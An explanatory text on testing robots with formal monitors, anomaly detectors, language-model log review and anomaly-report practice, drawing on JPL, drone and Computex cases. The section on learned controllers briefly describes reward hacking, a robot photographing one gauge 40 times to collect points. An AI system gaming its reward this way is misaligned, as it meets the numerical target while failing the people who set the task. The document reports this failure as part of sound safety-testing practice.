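A count of triggers serves nearly the same purpose and is easier to understand. LogScope prints how many events of each kind it used in evaluating a pattern, so an engineer can see whether there were any commands. The plant robot's report could read "14 stop commands, 14 passes, smallest margin 0.01 m/s".

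The distance requirement has no trigger, so counting is harder. The robot passes if it keeps away from people, if nobody comes near it, or if its person detector misses everyone. Testers therefore need to arrange some encounters and check the logged distances against footage from an external camera.

Testers can also check the monitor itself. If they copy run A's log, change the last speed from 0.04 to 0.07 m/s and run the check again, the monitor should report a violation. If it still reports a pass, the formula or its link to the log is wrong.

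### Wrong and missing requirements

The stop formula has a flaw that no amount of checking will reveal. "Eventually" needs only one moment, so a robot that slows to 0.04 m/s after 0.5 s and is walking at 0.30 m/s again 0.2 s later passes. The original English sentence has the same gap, but people reading it will probably assume that a stopped robot stays stopped. A stricter version is:

G (stop → F[0, 0.5] G[0, 2] (speed < 0.05))

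The speed now has to fall below the limit within 0.5 s and stay there for 2 s. Somebody still has to decide whether 2 s is enough or the robot should stand still until it receives a new command. The log also has to continue for up to 2.5 s after the command before the monitor can confirm a pass.

Formulas check only the requirements that someone has written, so a plant robot that never left its dock would still pass all three checks. JPL's general command pattern had a similar gap, which only the separate drill pattern covered.

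A model like the one in Predictive Varanus can catch some faults that no specific rule covers, because it lists what the robot may do and the monitor rejects everything else. For example, the monitor will report a violation if the rover moves to a point that nobody sent it to. This only works for events that are both recorded in the log and included in the model. The model must also be complete, because the monitor will reject harmless behavior that the designers forgot to include.

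### Robots that learn from examples and rewards

Many newer robots have learned controllers. Engineers train a neural network on recordings of people doing the task, or let it practice and give it a numerical reward for good results. Manganaris and colleagues describe these demonstrations and rewards as the conventional ways to specify such a robot's behavior, and contrast them with formal specifications.

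A formula is an explicit specification, because people can read what it requires and a monitor can check a log against it. Demonstrations are an implicit specification. For example, 500 recordings of an operator steering the plant robot around hoses show that the robot should avoid hoses, but they don't show whether passing 5 cm from one is acceptable. If the operator always passed on the left, a network trained on them may learn to go left even when a worker is standing there.

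A reward, which is a kind of formula, can be a poor substitute for what people want. If the plant robot earns a point for every sharp photograph of a gauge, it can earn 40 points by photographing the same gauge 40 times. Manganaris and colleagues list this problem, known as reward hacking, among the reasons for adding formal specifications.

A monitor can check a learned controller as easily as a conventional one. The stop formula needs only the commands and the speeds, so it works the same way whether a neural network or a hand-written program moved the legs. The check does require somebody to have written the requirement explicitly. Some learned detectors instead compare a run with the demonstrations, which can show that the run was unusual but not that it was wrong.

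Some researchers use the formula in training, rewarding the robot for a larger robustness margin. This encourages the robot to follow the rule but doesn't guarantee it, so testers still have to check the logs. Others try to derive formulas from demonstrations or plain-language instructions. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have tried most such methods only in very simple simulated settings, though a few recent ones extend to walking and driving. Even if the methods improve, someone will have to decide whether each formula expresses a requirement or just a demonstrator's habit.

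Some needs are hard to express as a formula. The plant's managers may want a robot that doesn't startle their workers. The testers could require it to walk no faster than 0.4 m/s within 2 m of a person, and a monitor could check that. But a robot that came silently round a corner at 0.3 m/s would pass the check and could still startle someone.

A formula has to refer to conditions that a program can determine from the log. A program can easily tell whether the robot is docked, because the charging contact is either closed or open. No sensor on the plant robot measures whether a worker is startled, so the testers would have to ask the workers. They could use the log to find each time the robot came within 2 m of a worker.

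## Detecting anomalies that no rule describes

Suppose the plant robot comes to a hose and stands in front of it for 20 seconds, turning slightly from side to side. Nobody is near it, nobody has told it to stop, and its battery is almost full. The robot meets all three requirements, but a tester would want to know why it was doing this.

An anomaly detector can flag such behavior without a formula for it, because it compares the run with a picture of normal runs.

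### Odd values, odd contexts and odd sequences

How much of the log a detector has to look at depends on what is odd about the run:

| What is odd | Example from the plant robot | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A single value | A knee motor reports 140 °C | A fixed limit |
| A value in its context | The motors draw 8 amperes while the robot sits in its dock | The value together with what the robot is doing |
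| A sequence of ordinary values | The robot turns 10° left and 10° right for 20 seconds | Several seconds of data at once |

Researchers call these point, contextual and collective anomalies. The plant robot draws 8 amperes whenever it walks, so a fixed limit low enough to catch the problem in the dock would also raise an alarm on every walk. A separate limit for the docked state solves this. No limit on the heading would catch the hesitation at the hose, because the robot makes 10° turns all day.

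A sequence of this kind slowed down one of the CERBERUS robots in the DARPA final. According to Tranzatto and colleagues, the robot came to two construction cones that were too close together for it to pass between. The program that chose where to explore planned a route through the gap, and the program that controlled the walking correctly rejected it. The first program received no feedback about the rejection, so it planned the same route several more times. Someone who read only one of these rejections in the log would see a safety check working as it should.

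### Plotting trends

The simplest way to find an anomaly without a rule is to plot the data and look at it. The CERBERUS team plotted data after every mission test to look for unexpected trends. Tranzatto and colleagues recommend this for finding silent bugs, which produce no error message. Their example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps taking memory without releasing it.

Say the plant robot starts with 4,000 megabytes of free memory and loses 60 an hour. After an hour-long test it still has 3,940, which passes any sensible limit. But a graph of its free memory shows a straight downward line that, if extended, reaches zero after about 67 hours. If the plant switches the robot on at 8 a.m. on Monday, the robot will run out of memory early on Thursday morning. Spirit's free memory had fallen in the same way during a readiness test.

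Other trends appear only when testers compare runs. If the plant robot's typical stopping time is 0.38 s in the first week and 0.39, 0.41 and 0.43 s in the next three, the robot passes every time but is approaching the 0.5 s limit. To see this, the testers need to record the stopping time, software version and conditions for each run. The brakes may be getting worse, or the testers may have moved to a smoother floor.

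Someone also has to choose what to plot. The joints alone provide 36 values, and some of the most useful quantities, like the delay between two of CERBERUS's programs, are not in the log and have to be calculated. A program can fit a line to every recorded quantity and list the steepest trends, so that a person looks at ten graphs instead of hundreds.

### Rules learned from good runs

A program can also infer rules from correct runs. Katz and colleagues mention techniques that look for properties all of these runs share and treat a violation as a sign of a bug.

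For the plant robot, such a program could start with templates like "A never exceeds a certain number" or "B always follows A within a certain time". It would fill them in from the logs of 50 good runs, discard every rule that failed in any of those runs, and check new logs against the rest. The surviving rules might include these:

- No knee motor gets hotter than 71 °C.
- "Stop received" appears within 0.03 s of every stop command.
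- The robot never turns right at the pump.

The last rule is probably an accident, because nothing happened to be standing on the left during those 50 runs. Such accidents are more likely with fewer runs. If a harmless event happens in 2% of runs, the chance that it is missing from all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, and the program will treat it as forbidden. With 200 runs, the chance falls to about 2%. With one run, which is all LogScope needs to learn a specification, it is 98%.

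An engineer can read the list and cross out the accidental rules, which is an advantage over a neural network. But the list may be long, because a log with 200 quantities has 19,900 pairs to compare, and some of them will follow a pattern by chance. Katz and colleagues add that these techniques typically need the source code and can work poorly on large systems.

### Classifiers trained on failures

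If a team has logs of failed runs, it can train a classifier, a program that sorts runs into correct and faulty ones. People label the training runs, and the program searches for combinations of measurements that separate the two groups.

In 2022, Katz and colleagues built a classifier based on how a robot's software executed rather than how the robot moved. They recorded 26 signals, such as the number of machine instructions, the number of times the program stored data and the highest memory address it used. They hoped these signals would reveal a fault before anyone could see it in the robot. In their example, one autopilot command writes too much data and overwrites the memory next to it. The unusual writes happen during that command, but the drone flies normally until a later command reads the damaged data.

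To get enough failures, the researchers created versions of the ArduPilot autopilot, each with one small code change, and ran each version on three simulated missions. This left 1,778 usable runs, 120 of them faulty. The classifier was a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the signals.

With data from a complete run, the classifier caught 90% of the faulty runs (its recall), and 99% of the runs it flagged were faulty (its precision). A classifier trained on 280 runs of the previous ArduPilot release had the same precision on the new release and a recall of 82%. A team could therefore train a classifier on its last release and use it to check the next.

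The classifier was much worse at detecting a fault while the run was still going on. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, never got much above 0.5. This may be partly because the researchers compared runs after equal numbers of machine instructions, so the classifier could not use the instruction count, which was one of the most informative signals. The weakness matters little for reviewing a finished test, but no one could have relied on the classifier to stop a robot in time.

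A classifier also needs examples of failures to train on, and it learns to recognize the kinds in those examples. All the faults in this experiment were small changes to the code. If the plant robot's knee wears out, its software may execute almost the same instructions as before, so the classifier could miss the fault.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It can be trained on normal runs alone. It then rebuilds normal data well and unfamiliar data badly, so a large error is a sign of an anomaly.

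A very small version for the plant robot could take four heading commands, one second apart, and reduce them to two numbers, the first heading and the rate of turn. For a steady turn with commands of 0°, 2°, 4° and 6°, a first heading of 0° and a rate of 2° per second reproduce the input with zero error.

At the hose, the commanded headings are 10°, −10°, 10° and −10°. The closest steady turn is 6°, 2°, −2° and −6°, which differs from them by 4°, 12°, 12° and 4°. The error is the average of the squared differences, which is 80. None of the four headings is unusual on its own, so the error comes entirely from their order. A real autoencoder learns from the training data which numbers to keep.

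MazraehKhatiri (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, used this method on drones that hesitate. The simulated drones had one forward-facing camera, so they had to turn to look around. When the obstacle-avoidance software could not choose a route, its heading commands swung back and forth. The hesitation was clearer in these commands than in the flight path, because a drone's inertia smooths out its movements.

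The program, called Superialist, cuts the heading commands into windows of five seconds and starts a new window every 2.5 seconds. Its autoencoder was trained on windows in which the drone was far from any obstacle. Even a normal turn at a waypoint causes a short peak in the error, so Superialist averages the error over four windows and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.3. Most of the training windows had an error below 0.05. Only 39 exceeded the threshold, and a manual check showed that the drone had been flying erratically in all of them.

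For the test, three people looked at plots of 731 other flights. They decided by majority vote whether each flight was erratic and whether it was unsafe, meaning that the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle or took a risky path within 3 m of one. The flights came from two sets:

| | First set (189 flights) | Second set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with an alarm | 30 | 162 |
| Of these, erratic | 27 (90%) | 155 (96%) |
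| Of these, unsafe | 13 (43%) | 120 (74%) |
| Unsafe flights without an alarm | 12 of 25 | 18 of 138 |

Superialist was good at finding erratic flights but much less reliable at finding dangerous ones. Some drones hesitated and then found a safe route, while others flew smoothly but too close to an obstacle. Even a perfect detector of erratic flying would have been right about danger only 50% of the time in the first set and 74% in the second. The link between erratic and dangerous flight may be even weaker, because the same people judged both from the same plot.

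The early warning is more impressive. On the unsafe flights that Superialist caught, the first alarm came before the drone got within 1 m of an obstacle, by an average of 50 seconds in the first set and 42 seconds in the second. That would be enough time for a person to take over, although all the flights were simulated.

### A comparison on two kinds of robot

*Detection of Anomalous Behavior in Robot Systems Based on Machine Learning* (Nissan and Aktar, 2025) compares an autoencoder with two simpler classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

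Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum z into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the plant robot's detector used only acceleration, with z = 2 × acceleration − 6, an acceleration of 1 m/s² would give a 2% probability of an anomaly and 4 m/s² would give 88%. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the normal and anomalous examples. The version in this study, like logistic regression, could draw only straight boundaries, which work badly if both very high and very low values are suspicious. An autoencoder does not have this limitation.

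The data came from a simulator. In one scenario a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, flew around obstacles. In the other, two wheeled Pioneer robots swapped places. For the anomalous runs, the researchers added random jumps in position and fluctuations in joint speed. The logs contained position, orientation, velocity, acceleration and rate of turn, and the table shows how often each method classified the data correctly, averaged over ten repetitions:

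| Method | Quadcopter | Pioneer robots |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 95.6% | 77.4% |
| Support vector machine | 88.3% | 74.5% |
| Autoencoder | No result | 80.4% |

Nissan and Aktar's conclusion that the best method depends on the robot is plausible, but their results are weak evidence for it. They give no autoencoder result for the quadcopter, so the autoencoder might have performed best there too, and logistic regression outperformed the support vector machine on both robots. On the Pioneer robots, the autoencoder was only three percentage points ahead, and they don't report how much the results varied across the ten repetitions.

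The artificial jumps were also abrupt, which probably made them easier to find than slow wear would be. None of the three methods used the order of events, so they might well have missed the plant robot's hesitation at the hose. The researchers plan to try a network that does.

Accuracy is also a poor measure when anomalies are rare, and the study does not state how much of its data was anomalous. If five out of 10,000 windows are anomalous, a program that never raises an alarm is 99.95% accurate.

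### Rare anomalies and false alarms

Suppose the plant robot's log has 10,000 windows, five of them truly anomalous. At one new window every 2.5 seconds, as in Superialist, this is about seven hours of operation. A detector catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags only 1% of the normal windows:

- Real alarms: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95
- Share of alarms that are real: 4.5 ÷ 104.45 = 4.3%

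The detector raises about 104 alarms, and roughly 100 of them are false because of the base-rate problem. There are almost 2,000 normal windows for every anomalous one, so even a small error rate on the normal windows produces far more alarms than the anomalies do.

The precision reported in published results also depends on the share of faulty runs in the test data. Katz and colleagues duplicated faulty runs until they made up half the data, a common way to keep a classifier from favoring the larger group. They did this to the test data as well. On such data, a precision of 99% and a recall of 90% mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the correct runs. At the original proportion of 120 faulty runs in 1,778, the same recall and false-alarm rate would produce about 108 real alarms and 15 false ones, a precision of 88%. If only five runs in 10,000 were faulty, the precision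 would be about 5%.

The drone flights were deliberately difficult, so erratic flying was common in both sets. In the second set, Superialist wrongly flagged seven of 376 steady flights, or 1.9%. At that rate, if only one flight in 100 were erratic, about a third of its alarms would be correct instead of 96%.

Testers can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more anomalies. The rates in this table are invented, apart from the second row, which repeats the example above:

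| Threshold | Anomalies caught | Normal windows flagged | Alarms | Share that are real | Review time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 505 | 1% | 25 hours |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 104 | 4% | 5 hours |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 13 | 23% | 39 minutes |
| Very high | 40% | 0.01% | 3 | 67% | 9 minutes |

The right threshold depends on the test. If the anomaly might be a robot that walks into people, five hours of review is worthwhile. The high threshold may be more sensible for a daily check of a robot that has run well for months, since reviewers who find nothing in 100 alarms will soon stop looking carefully. The low threshold is useless in practice, because seven hours of operation would take 25 hours to review.

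A team can also require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If each catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the normal windows, and their errors are independent, together they catch 81% of the anomalies and wrongly flag 0.01% of the normal windows. That means four real alarms and one false one. But the errors are rarely independent. A visitor who waves at the plant robot could set off both the detector that monitors its camera and the one that monitors its path.

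Joining neighboring alarms helps too. The 20-second hesitation at the hose covers at least seven windows, but a reviewer needs to look at it only once.

To set a threshold properly, testers need many normal runs that the detector was not trained on. They need about 3,000 separate windows without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, and more if the windows overlap, because overlapping windows share data.

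### Robots with learned controllers

Anomaly detection is particularly attractive for robots controlled by neural networks, because an engineer can't trace such a robot's hesitation to a line of code. Manganaris and colleagues describe these controllers as hard to interpret and poor at handling situations that differ from their training.

A vision-language-action model, for example, is a network that takes camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "close the valve", and produces motor commands. A detector could watch the pictures, the numbers inside the network or the commands, and each choice has a weakness. If the plant robot's floor is wet, a detector trained on pictures of dry floors may raise an alarm even though the robot walks well. A detector that watches the commands would detect pauses but might miss a robot that smoothly closes the wrong valve, like the drones that flew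 steadily into danger. The numbers inside the network might show that it is in a situation unlike those in its training, but they are available only if the developers log them.

To detect that the robot has operated the wrong valve, the testers need to check the result, for example with a sensor on the valve, and that check again depends on a written requirement.

The detector also needs new examples of normal behavior whenever the robot's network changes. The classifier that worked on the next release of ArduPilot had to handle only a small change between two versions of conventional software. Retraining a network can slightly change every movement the robot makes, and the old detector might then flag most of the run. Testers should at least repeat the false-alarm test each time they retrain the network.

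None of the robot experiments described here tested a vision-language-action model, so their figures do not show how well a detector would work on one. MazraehKhatiri suggests applying the method to another kind of robot. Engineers at ANYbotics had seen their four-legged inspection robot, ANYmal, hesitate and move erratically at narrow gaps. An autoencoder trained on ANYmal's normal commands might recognize this behavior, but the study did not test this.

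### Language models as log reviewers

A large language model can read messages such as "route rejected" and "goal reached" and compare them with what the robot was supposed to do. A tester could give it the plant robot's task and the day's event messages and ask what looks strange.

Most of the evidence for this comes from software agents, which are language models that use other programs to carry out tasks such as writing code or searching for information. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of these agents' logs. It excludes studies in which a language model reads the logs of conventional software, which would be closer to the logs of most robots. The survey is therefore useful for its methods and warnings but does not establish how well a language model would review a robot's log.

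Nine of the studies focus on detecting anomalies. Three of them calculate signals from the log, much like the detectors described above. One looks for repeated calls with similar content, which suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. The same method would have applied to the robot at the construction cones.

The other six use language models or similar programs to judge an agent's behavior against its task or safety rules. Long logs are a problem for these programs. One solution is to split the log into parts, judge each part and combine the results. Another is to select the relevant passages first and then judge them, but Wang and colleagues warn that the second step cannot recover a decisive passage that the first has discarded.

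The problem would be worse for a robot because most of its log is numbers. The plant robot's joints alone produce about 130 million values an hour. Another program would have to summarize them before a language model could read them, and a summary such as "walked to the pump, speed normal" would omit a trembling knee. It makes more sense to let ordinary detectors handle the numbers and give the language model their alarms together with the event messages.

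The survey also points out that the same run can satisfy one set of criteria and fail another. If the tester asks only whether the plant robot reached the pump, the language model may not mention the 20 seconds at the hose. The prompt should include the specification and a description of a normal run, and the testers should use the same prompt every day.

A language model may also describe an event that never happened. The testers can require it to give the time and the exact log line for every anomaly it reports, and a simple program can then check that the line exists. This saves people from searching for invented events, though the model's interpretation of a real line may still be wrong.

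The team should test such a reviewer before relying on it. The testers could plant 20 known anomalies in copies of old logs, mix those copies with several hundred normal logs, and count how many anomalies the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. They should run the same logs through it more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

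## How analysts turn an anomaly into a decision

The plant robot broke none of its three requirements when it hesitated at the hose, but somebody still has to decide whether to repair the robot, change the specification, leave everything as it is or stop testing.

JPL records such decisions on a form called an Incident/Surprise/Anomaly report. In *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations* (2004), Lutz and Mikulski describe its three parts: what the operator saw, what the analysis found, and what the project did about it. The report stays open until all three parts are complete and signed. Operators write one for every anomaly, including near misses, in which something like a fault monitor or a mode change happened to prevent a serious failure.

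### One anomaly from start to finish

The plant robot's reviewer first preserves the evidence by copying the log, settings, software version, map and any footage from an outside camera to storage where nobody can overwrite them. If the robot is still at the hose, a tester can save the last 30 seconds of full-quality video and copy the working memory before anyone restarts the computer.

The reviewer then fills in the first part of the report:

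| Entry | The hose report |
|---|---|
| Expected | Robot steps over the hose, walks round it or stands still until someone moves it |
| Observed | From 14:03:12 to 14:03:32, robot turned 10° left and 10° right about once a second, then walked round the hose on the left |
| Conditions | Dry floor, battery at 71%, nobody within 5 m |
| Unknown | Why the robot turned, and whether it has done this before |

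"The camera failed to recognize the hose" would be a bad description because it is a guess about the cause. A developer who read it might spend a day on the camera software when the fault is somewhere else.

Severity should depend on what the same behavior could cause in other circumstances. Nobody was near the robot this time, but it is 1 m long, so turning 10° about its middle swings its rear end about 9 cm to the side. If a worker were standing 0.55 m from the rear end on that side, the turn would reduce the gap to 0.46 m, which breaks the distance requirement. The reviewer therefore rates the hesitation as a possible safety problem, not just a delay.

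JPL's projects also considered whether they knew how to fix the problem. The criteria that made a report critical in Lutz and Mikulski's study included a serious risk with an uncertain fix and an unacceptable risk with no workaround. The plant robot's team could likewise give an unexplained anomaly a high rating and lower it once someone finds the cause.

Next, the testers try to reproduce the hesitation. They restore the map and settings, lay a hose across the path and send the robot to the pump ten times. It never hesitates, but a robot that hesitates in one run out of ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten clean runs, and it takes 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. The testers look at the video again and notice that the hose lay a little further to the right in the original run. With the hose in that position, the robot hesitates in six of 20 runs.

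Analysts who cannot reproduce an anomaly should leave the report open. JPL's engineers set aside an unexplained reset in ground tests of Mars Pathfinder, and it happened again on Mars.

The log shows the route planner switching between a route to the left of the hose and one to the right, but doesn't show why. The developers make the planner publish the length of both routes and repeat the test. The left route is 6.1 m long and the right one 6.2 m. Noise in the laser readings changes each estimate by up to 0.2 m, so either route can appear shorter. Every second, the planner picks the route with the shorter estimate, so the robot keeps starting to turn the other way.

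If this explanation is right, the hesitation should disappear when the testers move the hose so that one route is clearly shorter. They tried this, and the hesitation disappeared in all 20 runs.

Every program worked as its developers intended. The problem is a missing requirement, since nobody had written down when the robot may change its mind about a route. The team has four options:

- **Change the software.** The robot keeps its route unless the route is blocked or another is more than 0.5 m shorter. Noise can make the left route look at most 0.5 m shorter than the right one, so noise alone no longer causes a switch. The robot will sometimes walk up to half a meter further than necessary.
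- **Change the procedure.** Workers keep hoses off the robot's path. This costs nothing today but depends on every worker remembering it every day.
- **Change the documents.** The manual warns that the robot may turn from side to side at obstacles. Workers will be less surprised, but its rear end will still swing towards them.
- **Change nothing.** This would make sense if the next software version replaced the route planner anyway.

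The team can also combine two of these. One of the JPL projects first restricted its operations so that a problem could not recur, and later updated the software to detect and handle it. The plant robot's team could keep hoses off the path for two weeks while the developers write and test the new rule.

Before closing the report, the testers repeat the hose test with the new software. The robot used to hesitate in 30% of runs, so if the software had changed nothing, nine clean runs in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. They also block the chosen route halfway round the hose, because a robot that keeps to its route longer might get stuck. Finally, they search the old logs for similar turning. If it appears in three earlier runs, the reviewers missed it each time, and the team should find out why.

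### Who may close a report or stop a test

The developer who wrote the route planner is the best person to analyze the hesitation but should not close the report. Developers know what their code is meant to do, so they can easily read a log as confirmation that the code worked as intended. They may also have a deadline, and an open report can delay the release. A second person, who does not report to the developer and is not responsible for the release date, should sign the closure.

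That person also has to understand the evidence. Lutz and Mikulski had both worked on JPL's flight projects, but neither took part in testing or operating the spacecraft they studied. Each classified every report alone, then they compared answers and discussed the differences. One knew more about ground software and operations and the other more about flight software, so they caught each other's misunderstandings. Each spent two to six minutes classifying a report and checking it against the other's answer, and the few remaining disagreements took about five minutes each.

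This is an easy way to get a second opinion, but Lutz and Mikulski were sorting reports for research, not deciding whether to close them. Their experience does not prove that an independent signature prevents accidents. A company as small as Kelo may not have a safety department, but it could ask a developer from another project or an engineer at the customer's plant.

Stopping a test should require much less authority than closing a report. Anyone present should be able to stop a run, because losing a few minutes to an unnecessary stop is better than risking an injury. The test leader should be able to halt the whole series. Restarting it after a serious anomaly should require the independent person's signature.

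It helps to write the conditions for a halt before testing starts, when nobody is trying to save a particular run. For the plant robot, they might be:

- The robot fails to stop on command.
- The robot comes within 0.5 m of a person.
- A serious anomaly has no explanation, and the testers have no other way to keep people safe while they look for one.

The hesitation meets none of these conditions, because the testers can keep everyone 2 m away from the robot until the developers have repaired it. If the robot took 0.6 s to stop, the testers would have to halt the series, because the stop command protects people when something else goes wrong. A manager may overrule the test leader, but the report should then include the manager's name and reasons.

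### The study of JPL's anomaly reports

The hose report ended with a new requirement, a fairly common outcome. Lutz and Mikulski analyzed 463 reports from the integration and system testing of the two Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, and compared them with nearly 200 critical reports from seven spacecraft already in operation, launched between 1989 and 1999.

They classified the reports with a method from IBM called Orthogonal Defect Classification. For each report, they recorded when the anomaly occurred, what condition brought it out, what the project changed in response, and what kind of change it was. They then looked for reports in which people had learned something about the requirements, and found four kinds:

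| What people learned | What the project did | Test reports |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement was missing or incomplete | Changed the flight software | 46 |
| Requirements interacted in an unexpected way | Changed a procedure | 3 |
| Testers had misunderstood a requirement | Corrected the documents | 5 |
| Testers had misunderstood a requirement, and others could do so again | Nothing | 26 |

Together these make up 80 of the 463 reports (about 17%). Many of the others were software problems of a different kind. Of the 218 reports that led to a change in the flight software, only 46 involved a missing requirement.

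The missing requirements found in testing mostly concerned timing and starting conditions, where one component depended on another. In one case, a component had to wait at the start until a motor had finished its first movement. In another, the software had to switch off certain interfaces temporarily during an unusual sequence of events. Both omissions would have been hard to notice in the specification, because each component's own requirements could look complete.

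During operation, 11 of the critical reports led to new software requirements. Four of these made up for worn or broken hardware, such as a damaged solar array that could not deploy correctly. The other seven dealt with unusual events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft and made it hard to determine its position.

Another seven critical reports led to new procedures. In one case, a spacecraft carried out a maneuver twice because operators had loaded new software into a part of the memory that was still in use. The project wrote a procedure to prevent a recurrence and left the software unchanged.

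Where a mistake would have severe consequences, Lutz and Mikulski recommend changing the software instead of relying on a procedure. Several of the critical anomalies happened because people had not followed an existing procedure. A procedure may be good enough for a mission of a few months, but on a seven-year flight to Saturn, people leave the project and take their knowledge with them. The plant robot might work for ten years, so a rule to keep hoses off the path is a poor permanent solution.

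Only 36 of the 199 critical reports, or 18%, came from critical phases such as launch, landing or entry into orbit. About a third involved a rare situation: recovery from an earlier fault, a special procedure such as calibrating an instrument, or a hardware failure. This is a reason for the plant robot's reviewers to include quiet patrols and to look closely at what happens after an unplanned restart.

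The results are more than 20 years old and come from one organization. Lutz and Mikulski took the test reports from one project and the operational reports from seven, which they chose partly because those projects had filled in the database most consistently. They included minor reports from testing but only critical ones from operation. So the 17% is not a rate to expect on a walking robot. The four kinds of discovery probably apply better to robots, because robots also combine many programs with hardware that wears out.

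### When the software is right and the tester is surprised

In 31 of the 80 reports, the software did what the specification required, but the tester had expected something else. Lutz and Mikulski call reports that end without a change "false positives". These reports differ from an anomaly detector's false alarms, most of which a reviewer can discard, because they came from trained people who misunderstood how the machine worked.

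In one of these reports, a tester reset a counter, but the value that seemed to be its current reading did not change. The channel was deliberately transmitting the counter's high-water mark, the highest value it had reached so far, because the fault-protection software needed the worst case over a period of time.

Suppose the plant robot has a similar channel for motor errors. The counter reaches 7 and a tester resets it to 0, but the console still displays 7. The tester may conclude that the reset failed and try again. A more dangerous mistake is possible if a motor later develops a new fault. The counter climbs from 0 to 5 while the console still displays 7, and a tester who takes 7 for the current value will think nothing has happened.

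Nobody needs to repair the software in this case. Renaming the channel from "motor errors" to "highest motor error count" would probably be enough.

*Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, an earlier paper by Lutz and Mikulski from the same research, gives more examples. In one test, the software reported a cold boot, which starts from scratch, after a warm boot, which keeps some of the previous state. The specification required that report, but a reviewer who did not know this could misjudge what remained in the computer's memory. On another spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening or removing it.

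People repeatedly confused high-water marks with counters, and time since an event with absolute time. They also repeatedly had trouble distinguishing a component that was unavailable from one that was not responding, which matters when a health check has to identify a fault. Lutz and Mikulski suggest adding such patterns to inspection checklists and test cases.

JPL's projects closed 64 test reports without fixing anything, usually for good reasons. In several cases, a newer version of the software had already removed the problem. The exceptions are the 26 reports of confusion that could recur. Misreading a counter in a way that wastes a tester's afternoon could lead an operator to send the wrong command to a rover on Mars.

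It is not known whether such confusions recur. To find out, a project would have to leave them uncorrected and wait, and Lutz and Mikulski note that no project has volunteered to do this. They did find that knowledge gets lost, and one test report even described its finding as a "rediscovery".

### The humanoid that collapsed at Computex

Specified behavior is harder to tell from a fault when the specification and the log are not public. In 2026, a humanoid robot collapsed on stage at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, while a Qualcomm executive was presenting beside it. According to TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026), the robot was a 4NE1 Gen 3.5 from NEURA Robotics, running on Qualcomm's hardware. Qualcomm (2026) had announced a long-term partnership with NEURA in March.

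Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote* (2026) includes Qualcomm's explanation, issued on 31 July after a video had spread online. The company says a short communication problem triggered a fault in the prototype and started a controlled shutdown. It says the robot then lowered itself to its knees in a "safe-collapse" sequence to protect its surroundings, and that the safety systems "worked as intended".

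Tom's Hardware reports a sudden, noisy collapse that left the robot in a backbend, and TechSpot also says it folded backwards. Asianet Newsable (2026) reports that it fell on its face. None of the three describes it kneeling, but they agree that people had to carry it away.

An analyst would divide Qualcomm's explanation into four claims and look for separate evidence on each:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it |
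|---|---|
| Communication failed first | Time of the last message, compared with the first sign of a fall |
| The software started a shutdown | A logged shutdown event before the joints gave way |
| The shutdown was part of the design | A specification dated before the presentation |
| The robot carried it out correctly | Joint angles that match the specified movement |

The first three claims may well be true. The last is doubtful, because a robot that should end up kneeling but ends up bent over backwards has not completed the movement. It may have started to kneel and lost its balance. If so, the shutdown was specified, but the way it ended was a fault.

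Even if the robot collapsed exactly as designed, the requirement itself could be wrong. Dropping to the knees may be reasonable on an empty factory floor, but on the stage the executive was close enough that he spun away as the robot fell. An anomaly report should therefore also address whether the robot is permitted to collapse next to a person, and whether the people on stage knew that it could. Stagehands quickly covered the robot with cloth and removed it, which led some viewers to suspect that they had prepared for a fall. Such preparation would be sensible with any prototype, so it would not show whether the collapse was designed.

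The communication problem needs its own report, because a correct shutdown does not explain why the robot had to shut down. Qualcomm says data from the incident are helping to make the system more reliable, so its engineers apparently found something to improve. But the public explanation comes from a company that was using this robot to promote its processor. An independent analyst would need the log and the specification to confirm that explanation.

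### Reports that California requires

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads can't keep all their anomaly reports to themselves. They need a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the text, and California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the deadlines for test permits:

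| Report | Which tests | What a company must report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | All | Crashes covered by the federal reporting order of June 2025 | Within five days, with updates and monthly reports |
| System failures | With a test driver | Every time a driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Monthly |
| Immobilizations | Driverless | Every time a car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve or drive it | Monthly |
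| Hard braking | All | Speed drops by at least 3 m/s, with braking above 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly |
| Distance | All | Miles driven autonomously | Monthly |
| Police notices | All | Alleged traffic violations | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the notice as a priority | 

Collision reporting under the new rules began immediately, and monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, so there has been little time to learn from the reports.

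Companies must also report when nothing happened, so that the DMV doesn't mistake a missing report for a month without failures. For each system failure, they must give the time, place and cause in language a non-technical person can understand. The DMV can then ask for technical data from up to 30 seconds before the event. Every test car must also store the sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision in a form that nobody can alter, and the company must keep the data for three years.

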